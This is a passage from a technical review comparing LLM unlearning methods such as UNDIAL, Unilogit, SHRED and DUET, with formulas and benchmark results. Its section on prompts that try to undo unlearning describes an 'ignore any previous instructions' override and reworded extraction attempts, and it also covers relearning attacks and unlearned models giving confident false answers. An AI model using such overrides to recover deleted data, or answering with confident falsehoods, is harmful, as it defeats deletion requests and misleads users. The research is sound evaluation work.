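| Ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |

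On the books, simplified WHP nearly matched the oracle's verbatim recall but left factual recall almost unchanged. Extra training on the novels probably makes the reinforced model better at continuing a passage than at answering questions about it, so the subtraction has little effect on those answers. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty also removed the facts but reduced utility far more. On news, simplified WHP forgot more facts than the oracle and lost about half its utility.

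It also failed the privacy test. Its leakage score on news was 109.6, where zero would match the oracle. Given the oracle's result, this score implies that an attacker shown one deleted article and one unseen article could tell which was which about 98% of the time. MUSE labels the score as forgetting too little, but by its own definition a positive score means forgetting too much.

These results provide little evidence about the full method. The same may be true of the WHP baseline results on MUSE in later papers, including *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*.

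### Wrong answers and a second copy of the data

Yao and colleagues object that WHP replaces knowledge with false statements. When asked who Harry Potter is, the WHP model called him "a British actor, writer, and director". They argue that no answer is better than a wrong one. In their Harry Potter test, the model unlearned with LLMU mostly produced a single repeated text character.

One reply is that Eldan and Russinovich were trying to imitate a model that had never read the books, and such a model might also guess. This problem is also not unique to WHP. *Unlearners Can Lie* found that every representative method it tested failed on at least one of two aspects of honesty, self-knowledge and self-expression, although it used only WMDP.

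The objection still matters, because hard labels train the model to be confident in a replacement even when the teacher was unsure. An invented biography of Harry Potter does little harm, but in the address example the model would learn to say "12 Oak Street", where somebody else may live. A refusal would be safer for personal data.

The other objection, which Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) raise in *UNDIAL*, is that the reinforced model contains exactly the data meant to be forgotten, which is a serious risk if anyone gains access to it. The model also adds to the infrastructure a developer has to run.

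In the original procedure, the developer can delete the reinforced model after creating the labels. Until then, the developer also has the original model and the forget set, so the reinforced model adds another temporary copy of the data. The risk is greater in MUSE's version, which needs the reinforced model to generate every token. Dong and colleagues class WHP with methods that need a second model during generation, although Eldan and Russinovich fine-tune the original model. A developer who doesn't want a second model could use generic names alone, but the benchmark scores would be lower.

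## UNDIAL and its successors: copying the model's own predictions with the memorised token lowered

WHP needs a reinforced model and a dictionary of substitute names to estimate what an uninformed model would predict. UNDIAL (Unlearning via Self-Distillation on Adjusted Logits), by Dong and colleagues, uses neither. It takes the original model's predictions, lowers the memorised token's logit by a set amount, and trains the model to match the result. In its original form, it uses no data except the forget set.

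### A target that stays put

At each position t in the forget text, a frozen copy of the original model computes its logits. UNDIAL subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, xₜ, and leaves the others alone:

z_target = z_original − γ · e(xₜ)

Here e(xₜ) is a list with a 1 in the memorised token's place and 0 elsewhere. Softmax turns the adjusted logits into target probabilities. The student starts as a copy of the original model and minimises the cross-entropy between these targets and its own predictions, summed over the forget text. The targets never change, so this is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence.

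In the four-token example, setting γ to 3 lowers Elm's logit from 5 to 2. The target probabilities for Elm, Oak, Mill and Park are then about 0.20, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. The downward push on Elm's logit starts at 0.63 and shrinks to zero as the student's probability for Elm approaches 0.20. The table compares this with gradient ascent, again with steps of size 1 applied directly to the logits.

| Steps taken | Elm, ascent | Push, ascent | Elm, UNDIAL | Push, UNDIAL |
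|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 36 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1 | 0.20 | below 0.01 |

If the student overshot and gave Elm a probability of only 0.10, the gradient would reverse and raise it again. Gradient ascent has no such correction, so the model collapses unless something outside the forget loss stops it. The soft targets also hold Oak at 0.53, whereas WHP's hard labels would keep raising it towards 1.

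A stable target can still be a bad one, because no single γ suits both very likely tokens and less likely ones. Subtracting γ divides a token's odds by e^γ, which is about 20 when γ is 3. That takes Elm from odds of roughly five to one in favour to four to one against. But a token with a probability of 0.999 only drops to 0.98, so the model would still produce it nearly every time. Setting γ to 10 divides the odds by about 22,000, which lowers the 0.999 token to 0.04 but also lowers a token with a probability of 0.2 to about 0.00001.

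UNDIAL also lowers the probability of every token in the text, including words like "at" and "Street" that a model would predict even with no information about the address. Most later work on this method deals with one of these two problems.

### Fluency and multiple choice on GPT-Neo

Dong and colleagues first tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo, a family of older open models, using 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each that the models are known to have memorised. Extraction likelihood measures how many three-token sequences in the model's continuation of a passage also appear in the original text's continuation.

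To measure utility, they averaged accuracy on six multiple-choice tests and had the model continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages. MAUVE measures how closely the distribution of those continuations matches that of human writing, with 1 as the best score. The table gives results for the smallest model (125 million parameters). Strength means γ for UNDIAL and the amount of training for ascent and NPO.

| Method and strength | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition | Multiple choice |
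|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| Ascent, 1 | 0.174 | 0.573 | 15.1 | 0.053 | 0.499 |
| Ascent, 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 | 0.163 | 0.489 |
| Ascent, 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.990 | 0.404 |
| NPO, 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
| NPO, 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 0.138 | 0.421 |
| UNDIAL, 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 0.005 | 0.499 |
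| UNDIAL, 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 | 0.005 | 0.498 |

NPO and UNDIAL do about equally well when the aim is to halve extraction, but UNDIAL does better when the aim is to reduce it further. NPO's MAUVE score falls to 0.026 while extraction is still at 0.038, whereas UNDIAL lowers extraction to 0.019 and keeps a MAUVE score of 0.450. Raising UNDIAL's γ from 10 to 30 changes little, because the memorised token's target probability is already close to zero at 10.

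Multiple-choice tests miss most of the damage. At strength 3, ascent had cut MAUVE by five-sixths but average accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Like MMLU, these tests only require the model to choose between given answers. GPT-Neo 125M's accuracy also could not fall far, since guessing would score about 0.39 on the six tests. Even the ascent model with a MAUVE of 0.004, which wrote "the the the" endlessly, scored 0.404.

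Perplexity is misleading in the opposite direction. It falls as ascent ruins the model, because endlessly repeated text is easy to predict.

At strength 10, UNDIAL lost more than a third of its MAUVE score and its perplexity nearly quadrupled, although Dong and colleagues describe its outputs as high in quality even at low levels of memorisation. Their printed sample, a continuation of an article about a video game, is grammatical in places but contains phrases like "a two game-by two game mode".

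Larger models did much better. With 2.7 billion parameters and γ at 10, extraction likelihood fell from 0.389 to 0.089, while MAUVE fell only from 0.800 to 0.774. But when Dong and colleagues gave that model the true text up to some point, its top prediction for the next token was still the memorised one 77% of the time, down from 97%. Some of those tokens are ordinary words that any model would predict correctly. Still, a γ of 10 should have pushed most of them out of first place, so the student had probably stopped well short of its target.

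### News articles, with no retain set

On MUSE's news task, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA adapters and no retain set. Across several values of γ, UNDIAL gave a better trade-off between forgetting facts and keeping utility than the other methods, including versions of gradient ascent and NPO that did use retained data. They also tracked the model's distance from the oracle during training. NPO's distance on the forget set stayed flat at first, improved briefly, and then got much worse as the model collapsed. UNDIAL's levelled off at every learning rate and strength they tried. Larger values of γ left the model further from the reference on retained articles but did not make it collapse.

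As MUSE's forget set grew, UNDIAL's utility held up reasonably well, while that of gradient ascent and NPO dropped sharply. Over a series of unlearning requests, UNDIAL's utility stayed above 0.4, compared with about 0.55 for the original model, while every baseline's ended up close to zero.

Dong and colleagues ran ascent and NPO themselves to track distance from the oracle. For the comparisons on the trade-off, larger forget sets and repeated requests, they took the baseline results from the MUSE paper. UNDIAL's lead in those three comparisons could therefore come partly from the adapters, which restrict how the weights can change, or from other differences in training. They also didn't run a relearning test.

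### What other groups found

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common framework for running unlearning methods and compares eight of them on TOFU, giving each 27 tuning trials. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for forgetting, privacy (how well the model resists attempts to identify its training data) and utility. The last column below adds the ordinary average of the same three scores.

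| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Ascent with retain training | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

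UNDIAL came third. Its forgetting score is close to the oracle's, which is the target, and it did far better on privacy than NPO, but it is weak on utility. The ranking depends heavily on the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, UNDIAL would come seventh of eight, and ascent would rise from last to second. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes give very different orders. The harmonic mean makes more sense here because a method that fails completely on privacy shouldn't be able to make up for that by forgetting more than the oracle does.

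*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) also reports a loss of utility with UNDIAL. The paper's method uses a small language model to propose new unlearning losses and keeps the best ones, with UNDIAL as a baseline for removing 10% of TOFU's authors from Llama 3.2 1B. UNDIAL lowered the probability of the forgotten answers from 0.88 to 0.18, not far above the oracle's 0.12. But the model's ROUGE-L score on questions about real authors fell from 0.80 to 0.50, and its overall utility fell from 0.60 to 0.51, the lowest of the nine methods compared.

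UNDIAL did more damage to general knowledge when used to remove hazardous biology. When Batorski and Swoboda applied it to Llama 3 8B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 73% to 35%, and MMLU fell from 65% to 45%. After correcting for guesses as before, the model lost about four-fifths of its hazardous knowledge and half of its general knowledge. NPO did better on both, at 27% on WMDP and 51% on MMLU. UNDIAL's training may well have converged smoothly in this experiment, but smooth convergence doesn't prevent a large loss of general knowledge.

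### Unilogit: a target that follows the model

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove γ altogether. For each forget token they choose the reduction that brings its probability to exactly 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The logit that achieves this for token k is

z̃ₖ = log( Σᵢ≠ₖ exp(zᵢ) / (V − 1) )

In the four-token example, this lowers Elm from 5 to 2.3 and gives targets of 0.25, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07. A token with a probability of 0.999 would get a bigger reduction, so the method no longer has a weaker effect on the text the model has memorised most strongly.

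Vasilev and colleagues justify 1/V as a state of complete uncertainty. That is a sensible level for Elm in a vocabulary of four streets, but Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so the target is about 0.00003. A model that had never seen the forget text would give most of the words in that text a far higher probability, so in practice the "uniform" target bans the token.

Unilogit also computes its targets from the current model at every step instead of from the original one. It argues that if unlearning is working, the current model should be getting closer to the oracle and should therefore make a better teacher. In a test on 100 examples from MUSE's news task, Unilogit's targets moved closer to an oracle's predictions as training went on. UNDIAL's targets were no closer than the original model's unaltered predictions, and lowering γ towards zero only brought them back to that level.

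The result seems to conflict with the address example, where a γ of 3 brings the target much closer to an uninformed model, cutting the KL divergence from 1.05 to 0.24. Ordinary words probably explain the difference. An oracle also gives "Street" a high probability after a house number and a name, so lowering it there moves the target away from the oracle. Over a whole news article, such tokens may outweigh the few that carry the facts.

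The remaining change is from forward to reverse KL on the forget set. The push on the memorised token's logit becomes

p(1 − p)(z − z̃)

where p is the token's current probability and z − z̃ is how far its logit is above the target. It still falls to zero at the target. But the factor p(1 − p) makes it small when the model is nearly certain. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a probability of 0.999, the push is about 0.02, whereas forward KL with the same target would give about 1. Reverse KL nevertheless forgot more at the same level of utility when Vasilev and colleagues compared the two. One possible reason is that many near-certain tokens are ordinary words, which a weak push leaves mostly intact.

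A moving target has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. UNDIAL's fixed targets set the final probabilities of Oak, Mill and Park as well as Elm. Unilogit copies the relative probabilities of Oak, Mill and Park from the current model, so if they drift, the target drifts too. Running Unilogit's update on the four logits brings Elm to 0.25, as intended, but Oak finishes at about 0.63 instead of the 0.50 in the first set of targets. Mill and Park lose at least half their share. The full method limits this drift indirectly with the same KL penalty on the retain set that LLMU uses.

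### Unilogit's results

Vasilev and colleagues added that penalty to each of the methods, including UNDIAL, and compared them on MUSE's news task. A leakage score of −100 means an attacker can still pick out the deleted articles almost perfectly.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | −99.8 | 55.0 |
| Oracle | 20.3 | 33.9 | 0 | 52.3 |
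| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | −93.8 | 50.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4 | 41.5 | 59.1 | −99.8 | 53.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 2, higher learning rate | 22.6 | 25.9 | −98.1 | 30.8 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | −99.8 | 50.9 |

Unilogit has the best trade-off among the models that stayed usable, but it closed only a little over a third of the gap to the oracle on factual recall, so it still answered many questions about the deleted articles. At the higher learning rate, UNDIAL's recall fell below the oracle's, but it lost nearly half its utility. None of these models would protect against an attacker trying to find out whether an article was in the training data.

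Vasilev and colleagues ran their second test with Llama 3.1 8B on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people without access to a retain set. Neighbour scores measure knowledge of related subjects that the model should keep.

| Method and learning rate | Forget score | Neighbour score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 77.5 | 43.2 |
| Ascent, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.3 | 74.0 | 43.0 |
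| NPO, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| UNDIAL, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.9 | 73.2 | 41.9 |
| UNDIAL, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.2 | 65.5 | 41.0 |
| Unilogit, 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 20.4 | 65.7 | 41.9 |
| Unilogit, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 | 43.2 | 28.1 |

UNDIAL removed very little of the target knowledge, and doubling its learning rate damaged related knowledge without removing more of the target. Unilogit removed about as much as NPO and preserved more of the related knowledge. Plain gradient ascent also did fairly well here because training stopped before the model collapsed.

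The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the claim that Unilogit is robust to its settings. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ lowered the score on neighbours by 22 points and the reasoning score by a third. Limiting how far training lowers the memorised token's probability does not protect the rest of the network when there is no retain set.

Unilogit's strongest results come from a test on listings from eBay, where several of the researchers work. The task was to make a model forget one seller's listings but keep similar ones from other sellers. For a seller with 387 items, Unilogit reduced the overlap between the model's completions and the real listings from 89.3 to 0.2, while overlap on the other sellers' listings fell only from 80.8 to 78.2. UNDIAL reached 15.1 and 75.9. The gap in forgetting was smaller for a seller with 1,065 items, where Unilogit reduced the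 overlap from 48.9 to 31.5 and UNDIAL reduced it to 39.2.

This test had no oracle for comparison. The score of 0.2 is probably too low, because a model that had never seen those listings would still get some common product wording right. The average loss on the forgotten listings also rose to 6.64, compared with 0.29 on the neighbours, so anyone able to measure it could probably tell which seller had asked for deletion. The data are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

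Vasilev and colleagues tested only English text and models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that Unilogit treats every token the same, although some tokens matter much more than others for forgetting the target information.

### Lowering only some of the tokens

Dong and colleagues had already tried to solve part of that problem with FUNDIAL, a focused version of UNDIAL that uses a standard language parser to find nouns and named entities and applies the loss only to them. On GPT-Neo, it gave a better trade-off between extraction and MAUVE than plain UNDIAL. They admit that grammar is a rough guide to what is sensitive. A private fact may be in a verb or an adjective, and many nouns are harmless.

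Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, let the model's own confidence pick the tokens. Names, dates and unusual facts tend to be harder to predict than grammar and stock phrases. Hu and colleagues argue that this ordering survives memorisation. Even when a model knows a text by heart and gives every word a high probability, it should be slightly less sure of the name than of the comma after it. SHRED works as follows:

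1. Run the original model over the forget text and record the probability of each token. Skip the question or the opening words, where probabilities are low only because the model has little context.
2. Mark the P% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The default is 50%.
3. At each marked position, remove the memorised token from the target completely and rescale the rest. At every other position, use the original predictions unchanged.
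4. Train a copy of the model towards these targets with forward KL.

If "Elm" is among the marked tokens, the targets become 0, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A stronger variant, meant for facts the model could express in other words, removes the most likely tokens until the removed tokens account for 90% of the probability. Here it would also remove Oak, leaving only Mill and Park.

Unlike FUNDIAL, which ignores non-target words, SHRED trains the model to keep predicting them as it did before unlearning, so they serve as a retain set.

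With the formula as printed in the paper, the model would learn nothing. To save memory, the formula compares teacher and student only on the K most likely tokens left after the memorised token is removed. The student starts out identical to its target on those tokens, so the loss would be zero from the first step. The experiments did change the models, so the actual code presumably keeps the memorised token in the student's softmax.

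### SHRED's results

Hu and colleagues reran the competing methods in the OpenUnlearning framework and gave nearly all of them a retain set, which SHRED does not use. The table shows SHRED's own scores. Hubble is a set of models trained from scratch with and without certain inserted texts, so the models trained without them serve as an exact oracle.

| Benchmark | Forget score, original | Oracle | SHRED | Utility, original | Oracle | SHRED |
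|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
| MUSE books | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| RWKU | 0.801 | none | 0.277 | 0.635 | none | 0.565 |
| Hubble, facts about people | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Hubble, books | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.505 |

SHRED's forget scores were very close to the oracle's. It did best on Hubble's facts about people, where it matched the oracle and lost no general knowledge. On the two MUSE tasks, it lost between a fifth and a third of its utility. Hu and colleagues claim that SHRED has the best trade-off between forgetting and utility on all four benchmarks, but on RWKU one baseline with a retain set beat the listed SHRED model by about one point on forgetting and two on utility.

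On TOFU, SHRED's utility was higher than the original model's. The probability of correct answers about real authors rose from 0.07 to 0.25, apparently because training on invented authors had displaced real knowledge and unlearning restored some of it. But the probability of correct answers about the invented authors the model was supposed to remember fell from 0.99 to 0.74. A single utility score doesn't show this trade-off, and the loss would matter more than the gain to someone whose retained data resembled the deleted data.

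An example from Hu and colleagues shows that forgetting can be partial. When asked for the birth date of an invented author born on June 9, 1951, the SHRED model answered March 25, 1951. They count this as successfully unlearned, but the year is still right, whereas the oracle guessed 1971. SHRED may have left the year alone, since a model that has memorised the date could be very sure of "1951" once it has seen "June 9". The answer is also a confident falsehood, so Yao and colleagues' objection to WHP applies here too.

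Hu and colleagues varied P from 10% to 100% and got the best results between 50% and 75%. The 100% setting, which they treat as essentially UNDIAL, did worse than the lower settings throughout. This supports choosing tokens selectively, but it is an imperfect test of UNDIAL, which subtracts a constant rather than banning the token outright. They did not include UNDIAL itself as a baseline.

Batch size strongly affected privacy leakage. With one or two examples per step, SHRED's leakage score on MUSE news rose from about −100 to almost zero over roughly 10,000 steps. With 32 per step and the same training time, it hardly changed. Vasilev and colleagues used batches of 32 for their MUSE experiments, so the training schedule, as well as the targets, may have contributed to the very poor leakage scores they report for UNDIAL and Unilogit.

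With LoRA instead of full training, SHRED made the model forget roughly as much but left its utility about 8 points lower. This suggests that small adapters have difficulty lowering some tokens' probabilities without changing those of neighbouring tokens. Batorski and Swoboda used LoRA in their experiments, which could partly explain UNDIAL's poor results there.

### Relearning from 40 examples

TOFU's 10% task has 400 forget examples. To test how easily the knowledge returns, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 40 of them for 200 steps and measured the rise in the probability of the forgotten answers. They gave the oracle the same training for comparison.

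| Model | Rise in probability of forgotten answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.05 |
| SHRED | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.67 |

SHRED resisted the attack much better than NPO or RMU, both of which had seemed to unlearn almost perfectly beforehand. But it still regained three times as much as the oracle gained, so some of the deleted knowledge was probably still in the weights. The attack was also mild, using a tenth of the forget set. A determined attacker could train for longer or try several learning rates.

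SHRED also performed fairly well under repeated unlearning requests. After three rounds on TOFU, each covering a larger share of the authors, the model's utility had fallen by 0.08, about half as much as with NPO and RMU. Tens of thousands of extra training steps on a single request changed utility by at most 0.02 in either direction, so a developer would not need to find the right moment to stop training.

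### Where the approach runs out

Hu and colleagues list two limitations of SHRED, which are that users have to choose between its two variants and that they have to tune P. A more basic limitation is that the method can only lower the probability of tokens that appear in the forget text. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points unless they raised the learning rate so far that MMLU accuracy collapsed.

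To find the cause, Hu and colleagues checked whether any keyword from each correct answer occurred in the forget documents. It did for only 46% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with 93% of the biology questions. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that four were coincidences, such as "address" in a question about computer memory matching a passage about network hardware. From this they estimate that the documents teach perhaps 10% to 15% of what the cybersecurity questions test. Five matches is a very small sample, but the general point is sound, and they treat WMDP as outside SHRED's scope. A developer who wants to delete particular documents can use them as the forget set, but there is no complete list of the texts that taught a model to write malware.

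## DUET and LEAF-OPD: copying a teacher that has been instructed to withhold

UNDIAL and SHRED can only act on tokens in the forget text. To stop a chat model from discussing a whole subject, a developer can simply tell it not to in the prompt. A model told to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter will usually decline to answer questions about him. But the instruction only works while it is in the prompt, and a user may be able to persuade the model to ignore it.

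Two methods from 2026 use the instructed model as a teacher. The student starts with the same weights, sees the question without the instruction, and learns to respond as the teacher does.

### DUET's teacher and loss

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) puts a prefix before each question given to the teacher. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, refined the prefixes by trial and error. The Harry Potter prefix tells the teacher that it is supposed to have unlearned the series and should answer without knowledge of it. The cybersecurity prefix tells the teacher to refuse every question about computer security and provides the sentence to use.

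The forget set contains only questions, with no answers and no sample refusals. For the novels there are 100 of them, which Llama 3.2 3B wrote from the text. Together with the questions on unrelated subjects that serve as the retain set, they come to about 2,200 tokens, compared with 1.44 million in the books. For each question, training works as follows:

1. Give the teacher the prefix and the question, and record its logits for the first token of the answer.
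2. Keep the 1,000 tokens with the highest logits.
3. Give the student the question alone and record its logits for the same 1,000 tokens.
4. Add up the Huber loss over the 1,000 differences and update the student to lower it.

If d is the student's logit minus the teacher's, the Huber loss in its usual form is ½d² when d is between −1 and 1, and |d| − ½ otherwise. The push on a logit therefore never exceeds 1 and shrinks to zero as the student reaches the teacher's logit, so DUET has a stopping point, like UNDIAL and unlike gradient ascent. If the student gives Elm a logit of 5 and the teacher gives it 2, the push stays at 1 until the student's logit falls to 3, then shrinks to zero at 2.

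Retain questions go through the same four steps. The prefix should not change the teacher's answer to a geography question, for example, so training on these examples preserves the student's existing behavior without a separate retention loss.

Zhong and colleagues match logits because they think probabilities lose information about the teacher's confidence. But softmax discards only a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect what a model writes. That constant does matter a little here, because the loss doesn't constrain the rest of the vocabulary. A more important difference from KL divergence is that the Huber loss gives improbable tokens as much weight as likely ones. This may be why raising the number of tokens from 1,000 to 5,000 made both forgetting and MMLU scores worse.

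### DUET's results

The table shows the main results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first two columns give ROUGE-L scores on 500 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about general knowledge.

| Model | Harry Potter | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the prefix (the teacher) | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Ascent on questions and answers | 0.0 | 75.8 | 36.5 |
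| The same with a KL penalty | 36.9 | 85.0 | 60.6 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| UNDIAL | 29.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |

The student came within two points of its teacher on both sets of questions, and its MMLU score did not fall. The general questions are unrelated to the novels, so they can't show whether DUET also damaged neighbouring knowledge, as WHP did.

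Some of the baselines look weak. A model trained on refusals hardly refused at all, which is surprising, and the paper's list of training settings leaves that method out. Zhong and colleagues also describe UNDIAL as moving logits toward refusal tokens, which it does not do, so their UNDIAL results may be poor evidence of how the method performs.

The forgetting score can also fall for reasons unrelated to forgetting. When the teacher's prefix was only "Shorten your answer", the student's Harry Potter score still dropped from 40.0 to 27.6.

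DUET produced less forgetting in other models. Mistral 7B's Harry Potter score fell from 50.4 to 24.6, and its score on general questions fell by 16 points. Qwen2.5 3B's Harry Potter score fell from 31.9 to 16.7. The results also depend on the learning rate. Training Llama at a third of the chosen rate left its Harry Potter score at 24.8, while training it at a little over twice the chosen rate cut its general score to 52.8.

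On WMDP, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4% on biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% on cybersecurity. Its MMLU score rose from 58.1% to about 60.6% in both cases. RMU, run with retained data in the same comparison, did slightly worse on all of these measures. However, multiple-choice tests are usually scored using only the first position of the answer, which is the position DUET trains. The low WMDP scores may therefore reflect the training at that position more than the model's knowledge of biology.

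### Other teachers, and later tokens

In principle, any unlearned model could be the teacher, though a prompted one is convenient. Zhong and colleagues tried a model that had unlearned by gradient ascent. The student's Harry Potter score only fell to 19.5, while its general score dropped to 42.9 and its MMLU score to 54.5. When the student copied the ascent model only on the forget questions, its general score stayed at 77.8, but it forgot no more. A collapsed model is a poor teacher even on the subject it has forgotten, presumably because its first token doesn't start a sensible answer. Averaging the logits of three teachers (ascent, NPO and the prefixed model) was also worse than using the prefixed model alone.

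Copying only the first token sounds too little to change an answer, so Zhong and colleagues tested longer versions.

| Tokens copied | Learning rate | Harry Potter | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| First three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20.8 | 83.6 | 60.0 |
| First three | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 | 77.6 | 55.2 |
| Whole answer | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 | 77.3 | 55.9 |
| Whole answer | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 60.7 | 40.4 |

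The paper gives DUET's Harry Potter score as 4.9 in some places and 6.0 in others. When they scored similarly on general questions, the longer versions forgot no more than DUET and lost about six points on MMLU. They forgot more only at learning rates that did serious damage. Zhong and colleagues explain that the first token largely determines the rest of the answer, so once a reply has begun with "Unfortunately", the model will finish the refusal by itself.

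### Prompts that try to undo it

The main reason to train a student at all is that a user can override a prompt. Zhong and colleagues asked the 500 questions again with an added prompt telling the model to ignore any previous instructions. The teacher's score rose from 4.52 to 37.62, close to the original model's 39.99, while DUET's rose from 5.98 to 7.27.

The student had no earlier instruction to ignore, so this result confirms that the behaviour has moved from the prompt into the weights, but the attack is only a mild test of the student itself. A harder test rewrote the 100 MUSE questions as academic inquiries or requests for help with fan fiction, and asked each one ten times. DUET revealed the answer in 35.6% of attempts, although its ROUGE-L score was only 4.3 when the same questions were asked plainly. That was still the lowest leak rate of the four methods tested, slightly below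 FLAT, which trains a model toward a template reply and away from the forgotten answer, at 37.5%, and gradient ascent at 39.8%. There is no figure for the original model, so it is hard to know how much protection any of them gave.

### LEAF-OPD and on-policy distillation

A student that copies only the start of a refusal never learns what to do if it has already begun to answer. Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, address this with on-policy distillation, in which the student learns on text it writes itself. The student answers a forget question without the instruction. The teacher then reads the instruction, the question and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to those:

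L_forget = average over t of KL(p_teacher(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here c is the instruction, x the question and y the student's own answer. In ordinary distillation y would be a fixed text, such as a refusal that the teacher wrote, so the student would get no practice recovering from its own mistakes. On retain questions the same frozen teacher does not receive the instruction, so the student learns to keep its original behavior.

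The difficulty is that the student's early answers contain the facts it should forget, and a teacher given half a fact tends to complete it. For example, one TOFU question asks where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The instructed teacher refuses when it writes the reply itself. When it is given the student's sentence instead, it strongly disfavors the first token, but this effect soon fades and has almost disappeared by the time the text names Kuwait City.

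Pang and colleagues measure this with what they call the supervision signal. They take an answer that contains the fact and compare the probability the teacher gives each token with and without the instruction:

Δₜ = log p(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The signal is the average of −Δₜ over a stretch of the answer. A signal of 1 means that the instruction divides token probabilities by a geometric average of e, which would lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.33. A teacher counts as good if the signal is above 1 over both the whole answer and its second half.

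A teacher that fails to withhold is briefly fine-tuned to make its refusals firmer. For TOFU, the fine-tuning used 20 examples about invented people who are not in the benchmark. For MUSE, half of the forget examples began with up to 20 tokens of the real article, to train the teacher to refuse even after a leak had started. The student's training also starts from the fine-tuned teacher.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem in models that take images as well as text. Its method removes the name to be forgotten from the teacher's predictions before the student copies them.

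LEAF-OPD depends heavily on the teacher's quality. The table shows ROUGE-L on the forgotten TOFU authors, where the original models score above 0.93.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Good teacher, reverse KL (the main version) | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Good teacher, forward KL | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Bad teacher, reverse KL | 0.736 | 0.554 |
| Bad teacher, forward KL | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| First token only, reverse KL | 0.917 | 0.270 |
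| First token only, forward KL | 0.449 | 0.288 |

The direction of the KL divergence matters little with a good teacher but a great deal with a bad one. Suppose the only two options are "Sorry" and "Elm", the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.0001. Forward KL raises the student's logit for "Sorry" by about 0.9 per step. Reverse KL raises it by only about 0.001, because it scales the update by the student's own probability. With a bad teacher, the few tokens that carry any signal are ones the student almost never produces, so the student learns very little from them under reverse KL. In both directions, Qwen's utility was lower with the bad teacher, at about 0.55 compared with about 0.64 with a good one.

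The poor results for the first token alone seem to contradict DUET. Neither paper tested the other's method, but differences between the tasks could explain this. Pang and colleagues' Llama 2 had learned the TOFU answers almost word for word, and an answer like the one about Al-Kuwaiti opens by repeating the name in the question, so its first token reveals nothing. DUET's Llama was never fine-tuned on the novels. DUET also compares the logits of 1,000 tokens and uses a different loss.

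### LEAF-OPD's results

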